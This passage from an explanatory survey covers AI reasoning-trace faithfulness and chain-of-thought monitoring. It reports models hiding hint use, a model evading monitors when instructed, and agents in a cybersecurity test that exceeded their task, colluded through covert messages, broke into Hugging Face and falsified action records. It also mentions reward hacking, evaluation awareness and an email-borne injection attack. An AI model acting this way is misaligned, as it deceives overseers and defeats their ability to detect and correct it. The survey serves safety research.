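Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When a hint influenced an answer, the trace acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and the new definition of acknowledgement was broader.

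The definition matters a lot, as the table shows. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
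|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The traces nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many of them the model apparently went on to justify the answer on other grounds. Such a trace is faithful only if mentioning a cause is enough. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by Claude's judgement.

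Some of the unacknowledged hints may not have influenced the answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the answer changed to the hinted option, but ran each question only once without a hint, so the study did not measure how often answers change by chance. The sixth kind of hint only reordered the options, and 186 of 5,976 answers (3%) switched to the target. If answers switch by chance about that often, the hint had no influence in more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row.

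The traces were at least more informative than the final answers. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces and 28.6% of the answers. The prompt asked for exactly one option, so models had little reason to add an explanation to their answers. This weakens Young's interpretation of the gap as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

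An agent also gets information from emails, files and web pages that it opens with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are as open about these sources in their reasoning traces. They gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a cue about the user's views.

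The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material that implied them, such as emails or a browser history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call that the researchers had written into the conversation. A second model then read each trace, but not the answer, and looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user. Mentioning the user's views wasn't enough.

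All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool instead of a user message, and less often when it was only implied. Among answers that matched the user's views, the gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Implied cues are harder to read, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since the estimated gap was still 13 or 14 points for cues that models rated as equally clear.

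To measure how often a model tailors its answer silently, Gema and colleagues calculate

silent adoption = (share of answers that match the cue) × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half of the answers match and 60% of those traces don't record the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Longer reasoning reduced it in OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models but made no detectable difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

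These figures may include coincidental matches. Each cue points to one of two opposing sides, so a model that ignored the cue but took a side would match it about half the time. Overall, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only questions on which the same model took no firm position without a cue, but that doesn't prove that the cue decided the answer. If cues in tool results influence models less, more of the matches there will be accidental, and in those cases a trace that doesn't mention following the cue isn't leaving anything out.

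Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between user messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent adoption became more common with user messages.

Traces can also be unfaithful without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. If a model says yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Seine and when asked whether the Seine is longer than the Rhine, at least one of its written arguments must be unsound. Reasoning models gave fewer unfaithful traces than other models in these tests, but still gave some.

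None of these experiments requires a long plan. A model can adopt a hint or a political preference without working anything out, so it may make little use of its trace. The closest test to planning that Young describes used 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, their traces could often mention what misled them but leave out the help that made a plan succeed.

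### Editing the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues (2023) in which models could still reach the correct answer after the researchers cut the trace short or inserted errors.

This result has two possible explanations. Suppose a researcher changes a line in the truck agent's trace to place the package in Lyon, but the agent still loads it in Paris. The agent may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake by rereading the task. Correcting the mistake would be a sign of good reasoning, but a simple count of unchanged answers doesn't distinguish the two cases.

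The position of the edit also matters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study that corrupted individual steps and found that steps stopped influencing the answer after 70% to 85% of the trace, apparently because the model had already settled on it. The paper proposes testing whether the answer depends on each step (necessity) and whether the step is enough to support the answer (sufficiency).

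The effect of reinforcement learning on faithfulness is unclear. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that training on checkable answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct outcomes improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. The two studies may have measured different things, but neither suggests that rewarding correct answers is enough to make the written reasoning faithful.

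When an edit does change the answer, the answer depends on the text in some way. The model may still use that text differently than a human reader would, and the next experiment shows how large the difference can be.

### Mazes with the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether a reasoning trace has to be correct to be useful. They trained language models on traces from the search algorithm A* to find paths through mazes.

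A* keeps a list of squares to examine. For each square it records g, the number of steps needed to get there, and h, an estimate of the steps left to the goal. It then examines the square with the lowest g + h. One example maze starts at (21,18) and has its goal at (10,0). If h ignores the walls, it is 11 + 18 = 29 at the start. Moving towards the goal, to (20,18), gives 1 + 28 = 29, while moving away, to (22,18), gives 1 + 30 = 31, so A* examines (20,18) first. A trace records each such square with its g and h, and ends with the final path.

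In one set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an existing language model on 50,000 mazes of 30×30 squares. One version learned only from mazes and their solutions. Another also learned from the A* traces, which the researchers had turned into sentences with a fixed format. That format allowed a program to check the traces the model later wrote, much as VAL checks a plan.

Stechly and colleagues also trained models on corrupted traces unrelated to the maze being solved. These models could do about as well as those trained on correct traces. If the models had been solving mazes by following the search in their traces, training on wrong traces should have made them much worse.

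Training on traces can therefore help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The extra text may give the network more computation before it has to produce a path. But a model trained on irrelevant traces does better if it learns to ignore their meaning, so its success doesn't show that a model trained on relevant traces ignores it too. DeepSeek-R1 and similar models also develop much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning, which can favour whatever text leads to correct answers.

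### The dispute over traces as thought

Kambhampati's group objects to treating traces as a model's thoughts, and the title of the maze paper calls them "reasonless intermediate tokens". Language models learn to write from human text, including many worked solutions, so their traces would look like human reasoning whether or not the models worked that way. DeepSeek-AI's main reward doesn't check the reasoning. A fluent trace can therefore make a reader trust an answer more than the evidence justifies.

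One reply is that a model must use its trace to solve hard tasks. To follow a thousand swaps of numbered cups, for instance, it has to write down intermediate results and reread them, as Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem suggests. A model can follow a hint to choose option C without such a record, so models may omit hints from their traces and still rely on those traces for difficult work. METR made a version of this argument in 2025 in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*.

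The reply is convincing about intermediate results, but less so about reasons. An agent planning a delivery may need to record where every package is, and its plan will fail if the record is wrong, but it doesn't need to record why it chose to serve one customer first. The theorem also doesn't require a record that people can read. A model could in principle store an intermediate result in an odd choice of words, although many traces contain clear running totals, which are a simpler explanation of how the traces help.

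Both sides agree that traces can help a model get the right answer even if some of their content is wrong or irrelevant, and that a cue can have an effect without being mentioned. They disagree about how much a reader can infer from a trace that looks sensible. The answer probably varies with the task. The maze models are evidence that a trace can help without being meaningful, and the cup problem shows why some traces need to carry real information.

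### Plans that the model doesn't write down

A model can also plan without writing the plan down. In the best-known example, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymed the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", with a second line ending in "rabbit". Researchers looking inside the network found that patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

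When the researchers suppressed these patterns and added one for another word, the model often wrote a different line leading up to that word. Across 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes improvises or because their method missed some plans.

*What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler methods to show the same kind of planning in many other models. It also connects planning to the hint experiments. If a model writes a trace to justify an answer that a hint suggested, it must have considered the answer before writing the justification. The model has then planned the trace's conclusion in advance and did not reach it through the steps it wrote.

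In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to read some of these unwritten plans. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a network's internal state makes the model more likely to write, either next or later on. At each layer, a long list of numbers, h, represents the current token and its context. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect the final layer and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gave them a table of numbers, J, for each layer, from which they calculate

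word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the result, W converts final-layer values into word scores as the model itself does, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Averaging over many texts leaves out effects specific to one text, so the words that remain are those the state generally makes more likely.

Given a line about a soldier marching into the night, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "coming fight". The lens had already listed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme also affected the words leading up to it.

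The same method works on short chains of reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with one unwritten step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

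The spider pattern might have worked only because it already contained some information about the answer, 8. To test this, the researchers compared two interventions, one replacing the animal and the other replacing the number. Replacing the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

### Present in the network, or in use

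The lens readings alone could not have shown that these words affected the answer. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares a pattern that merely reflects a decision to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Changing "spider" to "ant" changed the answer, so that pattern did more than reflect a decision.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 used a pattern for some tasks but not for others. The researchers gave it passages in a language such as Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all the tasks, so the researchers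 couldn't tell from its readings which tasks used the pattern.

Probes have the same limitation, including the one Huang and colleagues used to find correct judgements that were missing from models' answers. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may never use it. Researchers can also intervene by changing the network's internal values and observing the output. This can show that the output depends on those values, but not that they are the only cause, and a failed intervention may mean only that the researchers changed the wrong thing.

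The same study also gives some evidence that hard tasks make models rely on their traces. The researchers removed the ten strongest patterns that the lens found at each token, across many layers. Sonnet 4.5 still did well on multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest version of the removal cut its accuracy on questions with an unwritten step to nearly zero. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold results that the network would otherwise have to keep internally.

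This supports the view that a trace can carry out part of the reasoning, at least in arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the trace gives a full account of it. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. The couplet and spider experiments involve one planned word or one unwritten step, so they are much simpler than a delivery plan with hundreds of actions.

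### A Sokoban player that writes nothing

Some systems plan over many moves without producing any text. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network called DRC that had learned to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The network is model-free, so nobody gave it a simulator or a search procedure for trying out moves. It takes the puzzle as input and outputs its next move.

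Bush and colleagues first used probes to look for information that a planner would need, which in Sokoban might include where a box will go next. They then traced how the network built its plan before acting. Probes can show what the plan contains but not whether the network uses it, so they also changed the plan inside the network and found that its behaviour changed. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together than either is alone.

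The network's method closely resembles a bidirectional search that works forward from the start and backward from the goal, developing many parts of the plan at the same time. The network learned this method from rewards alone. During training, it began to form plans at about the same time as it began to play better when given extra time to compute before moving.

Reasoning models also do better with more computation, which in their case produces a longer trace. This improvement is not enough to show that a model's plan is the one in its trace, because the Sokoban network gets a similar benefit without writing anything. To show that, researchers would have to find the plan inside the model, change it, and compare the effect with the plan written in the trace.

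## Reasoning traces as a check on what an agent intends

A reasoning trace can give a useful warning even if it omits much of what caused an action. If the truck agent writes that it will falsify the delivery log, a supervisor can stop it without knowing what else went into the decision. Two philosophers have argued that language agents are unusually safe because people can read their reasoning, and AI companies now measure how often monitoring these traces works.

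*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) claims that language agents are much safer than reinforcement-learning agents because language agents keep their goals and plans in sentences that people can read and change.

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what the resident sees, has a language model pick out the important memories, and asks the model for a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking for votes. Anyone can read his reasons for doing so in his file.

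### Goals in plain English

In reinforcement learning, a designer has to turn a goal into a numerical reward, and can easily get it wrong. In one case Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to turn the brick upside down instead. A user can ask a language agent in words to put the red brick on the blue one, and a model like GPT-4 can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

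This is a real advantage, but the model learned to follow instructions partly from rewards, which can be wrong in the same way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention a system trained on human ratings that learned to hold its arm between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A model rewarded for passing tests may treat "repair this program" as a request to make the tests pass. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation.

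An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys where there were many chests and few keys. In a new environment with few chests and many keys, it also collected keys it had no use for. Another agent, which had learned to find yellow diagonal lines, tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line. Its training had never separated colour from shape. A user can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters, and can explain that keys are only useful for opening chests.

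Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test this claim on an agent that runs a deep-sea mining vessel, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might carry on mining, but reply that a person might too, and that the agent would probably still write down its reasons. They thereby largely give up the claim that the agent's goal will generalise well, and rely on its written reasons instead.

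The question is whether the written goal or habits from training control what the agent does. A model can understand an instruction perfectly and still not act on it.

### Replies about hidden motives

The third claim is that people can understand a language agent through its reasons, as they understand a colleague without examining her neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that if GPT-4 lists the pros and cons of a plan, the list will match how it would change the plan in other circumstances. The hint experiments come close to testing this prediction, and models often failed them.

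Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of an early result of this kind and gave two replies, but neither is convincing. They argued that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, but agents read emails and web pages full of other people's opinions, and Gema and colleagues found that models are less likely to mention cues from such sources. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reported that GPT-4 didn't show the effect when they tried to reproduce it, but newer reasoning models do leave out hints that influenced them.

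Another worry is that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its output is driving an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. This reply was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because companies now train models to work as agents and the harness gives them a list of their tools.

Their other reply is stronger. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to pass through the agent's memory, where people could read it. This check works only if the memory is readable, and the Provider Adapter used for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 keeps the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, though OpenAI presumably can.

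The model also receives its written goal in the same input as everything else the agent reads, so an email that tells the agent to ignore its owner is a simple attack on the underlying model. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay asked why it didn't discuss attacks on the underlying model, which earlier work on a similar design had treated as a problem whose solutions had significant drawbacks.

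Yum, another philosopher, objects that an agent which reliably follows instructions is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original argument concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system. This reply describes the paper fairly, but it does not show whether the total risk goes down.

### How much safer?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which assumes that somebody builds an AI system with general, human-like abilities. It multiplies the probabilities that avoiding power-seeking is much harder than ignoring it (0.4), that some systems meet inputs that set it off (0.65), that it grows until humanity permanently loses power (0.4), and that this counts as an existential catastrophe (0.95):

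0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then cut the first and third probabilities to a tenth and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

In one of their illustrations, the risk falls from 10% to 0.05%. In another, which assumes more modest reductions, it falls to 1.9%. They estimate the overall reduction at about a factor of ten.

All three cuts depend on the assumption that written goals and plans really control the agent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this is false, in which case the original 10% risk applies in full. The average risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.05%, or about 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the assumption fails. So the conclusion depends much more on whether real agents resemble an ideal language agent than on how safe the ideal one would be.

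### After reinforcement learning

An agent that runs on a reasoning model is both a language agent and a reinforcement-learning agent, two kinds that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast. The model's reinforcement learning brings back the problems of wrong rewards and wrong generalisation. Users can still set a new goal without retraining the model, but they can no longer assume that its only aims are the ones they wrote down.

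Reinforcement learning also gives a new reason to read the traces, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. An ordinary chat model's step-by-step reasoning is part of its output, so training pushes that reasoning to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's trace is usually not under that pressure, because the reward depends on the final answer. The trace can therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to cheat.

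Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal such an intention. On a hard enough task, such as the one with the numbered cups, the model needs the trace as working memory. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning from habit. The first reason is much more reliable, but it doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning, such as deleting a database with one command.

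### What each kind of system leaves behind

A symbolic planner leaves the best record. In the truck problem, its goal is one line of PDDL, and a programmer can log every state it examines. But an explicit goal can still be wrong. If the customer needed the package by noon and nobody put that in the file, the planner may find a valid plan that delivers it too late, and even a complete record will show no sign of the problem.

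A game-playing policy produces no explanation of its moves, even though its designers know exactly what they rewarded. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in a 2016 match, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Researchers have to experiment on the network itself to find such a system's plans, as Bush and colleagues did with a network that plays Sokoban.

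A language agent's reasoning trace is readable, but nobody can guarantee that it is complete. A supervisor also has to check both the goal stated in the instructions and the goal the model is actually pursuing. The stated goal may be wrong in the same way as a line of PDDL. The trace is useful mainly as evidence about the goal the model is pursuing.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can use an agent's output to predict or detect a particular feature of its behaviour, such as cheating. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, point out that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a truthful trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. The trace doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. If a model always writes a certain odd phrase before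 it cheats, a monitor can use the phrase to predict cheating even though it doesn't explain the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the paper's 13 evaluations, which are of three types:

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Run the same task with and without a change, such as a hint | Evidence that the change influenced the model |
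| Process | Set a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a certain theorem | The solution the model used |
| Outcome property | Set a task where the result reveals the behaviour, such as a program that can't honestly pass its tests | Evidence of that behaviour, such as a decision to cheat |

The score multiplies two rates:

monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone)

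A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 95 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues chose this measure because models cheat at different rates, and F1, a common alternative, changes with the rate even when the monitor is no worse. For example, a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones has an F1 score of 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating, but about 0.66 if only 1% do. Their measure is 0.98 in both cases.

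A stable score is good for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor raises when cheating is rare. If one run in 10,000 involves cheating, the same monitor raises about 100 false alarms for every real case. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

In these tests, monitors given only the trace did much better than those given only the actions and final answer, and monitors given everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint or done something "sketchy" also helped, mostly because of its new trace rather than its reply to the user.

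Monitorability varied with the behaviour and was very low on Scruples, a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

Running 13 evaluations takes a lot of resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests a less demanding method, which is to ask a language model to rate two simpler qualities, legibility and coverage. However, a clear, thorough trace can still omit the fact that matters most.

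### How training can spoil the record

Korbak and colleagues warn that traces may become less informative, partly because of training. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model could stop cheating or only stop writing about it, and both would earn the same reward. Guan and colleagues tried to make models less monitorable by rewarding them directly for what their traces contained, and their tests detected the reduction.

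OpenAI hides reasoning traces from the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The company says the model should learn to treat the trace as a private space, like a person's private thoughts, where it can write anything without punishment. Even if the analogy is inexact, a model has less incentive to make its trace look good when the trace never affects the reward.

Hiding the trace doesn't fully shield it from the effects of training. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so learning to make answers look good can also change how it writes traces. A penalty for long reasoning can teach the network to skip steps. If developers find cheating in traces and repair the tasks that allowed it, they may end up selecting models whose cheating is harder to spot over several rounds of training.

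In 2025, OpenAI found that monitorability hardly changed during two of its large reinforcement-learning runs, apart from an early rise. It warned that two runs were little evidence and that much longer training might have a different effect. Some researchers are trying to improve monitorability. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), for instance, develops three training methods aimed at the intervention tests.

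Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding good reasoning directly might make models safer, and that a small loss in the monitorability of their traces could be worth accepting if it does.

#### Models that know they are in a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is less reassuring.

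Traces are one of the main ways to notice the problem, but counting those that mention a test misses cases where a model recognises a test and doesn't write that down. A higher count can therefore mean that a model recognises tests more often, or only that it writes this down more often. A single run also can't show how common the increase is.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it writes there. It could also sometimes escape detection when OpenAI told it to. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

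Shorter traces are harder to monitor, but length can't be the whole explanation for Astra's lower scores. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card (the safety document published with it) reports significantly lower scores than Sol's at most output lengths.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a critical post on LessWrong, quotes the system card as reporting the decline on the standard evaluations too.

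OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This may well be a real improvement, but to the extent that the flags depended on incriminating traces, a model that writes fewer of them would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Astra has more control over its reasoning trace than earlier models had. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented their lack of control as reassuring. But more control doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the models had to control and which monitorability test the researchers used.

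The network's design may also matter. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", so part of its reasoning isn't in ordinary language. A network with recurrent depth passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more dependent steps before it writes a token. It could then follow more of the cup swaps without writing them down, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' main reason for expecting traces to be informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the original news report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the design. Nobody has shown publicly that the design caused the decline.

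*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token after another. It was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary model it resembles, even though its reasoning traces were shorter.

### What the Hugging Face traces revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates why. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

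In the test, each agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and the instructions clearly ruled out other approaches. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

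Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret codes, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a code they had got by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check. The table shows the motives that an AI analysis found in the traces of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, some of which could have several motives.

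| Motive in the trace | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions were the main motive for about 30, though the investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart. They didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

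The agents' actions support the same conclusion. They ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked, and one leading agent lost interest in Hugging Face after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. These actions are stronger evidence than the written motives alone, because causes missing from the traces wouldn't easily explain why hundreds of agents worked on the same unnecessary problem.

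The records also show extensive coordination. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, though they still argued. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group, and described this in their traces as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher's simpler explanation was that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

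Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but such restraint was rare. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so.

This is hard to reconcile with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first two claims, because the agents understood clear instructions in English and pursued a passing score anyway. It fits the claim about readable reasons much better. The investigators could reconstruct motives from the traces partly because the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although they wanted to alter the records of their actions.

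#### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues are confident about the scale of the incident but more cautious about motives. From a sample of messages, they estimate that their records cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the main period. Agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the records. The cases found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones.

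The investigators' largest reservation is about how they analysed the records. Many were millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also driven some of the attackers, to read them. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made the agents look better intentioned or more impressive than they were. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

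The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks, though they again warned that their search could have missed stronger examples. They were reading traces from Sol, which are more revealing than Astra's, so a similar incident with Astra could leave weaker evidence of what its agents were trying to do.
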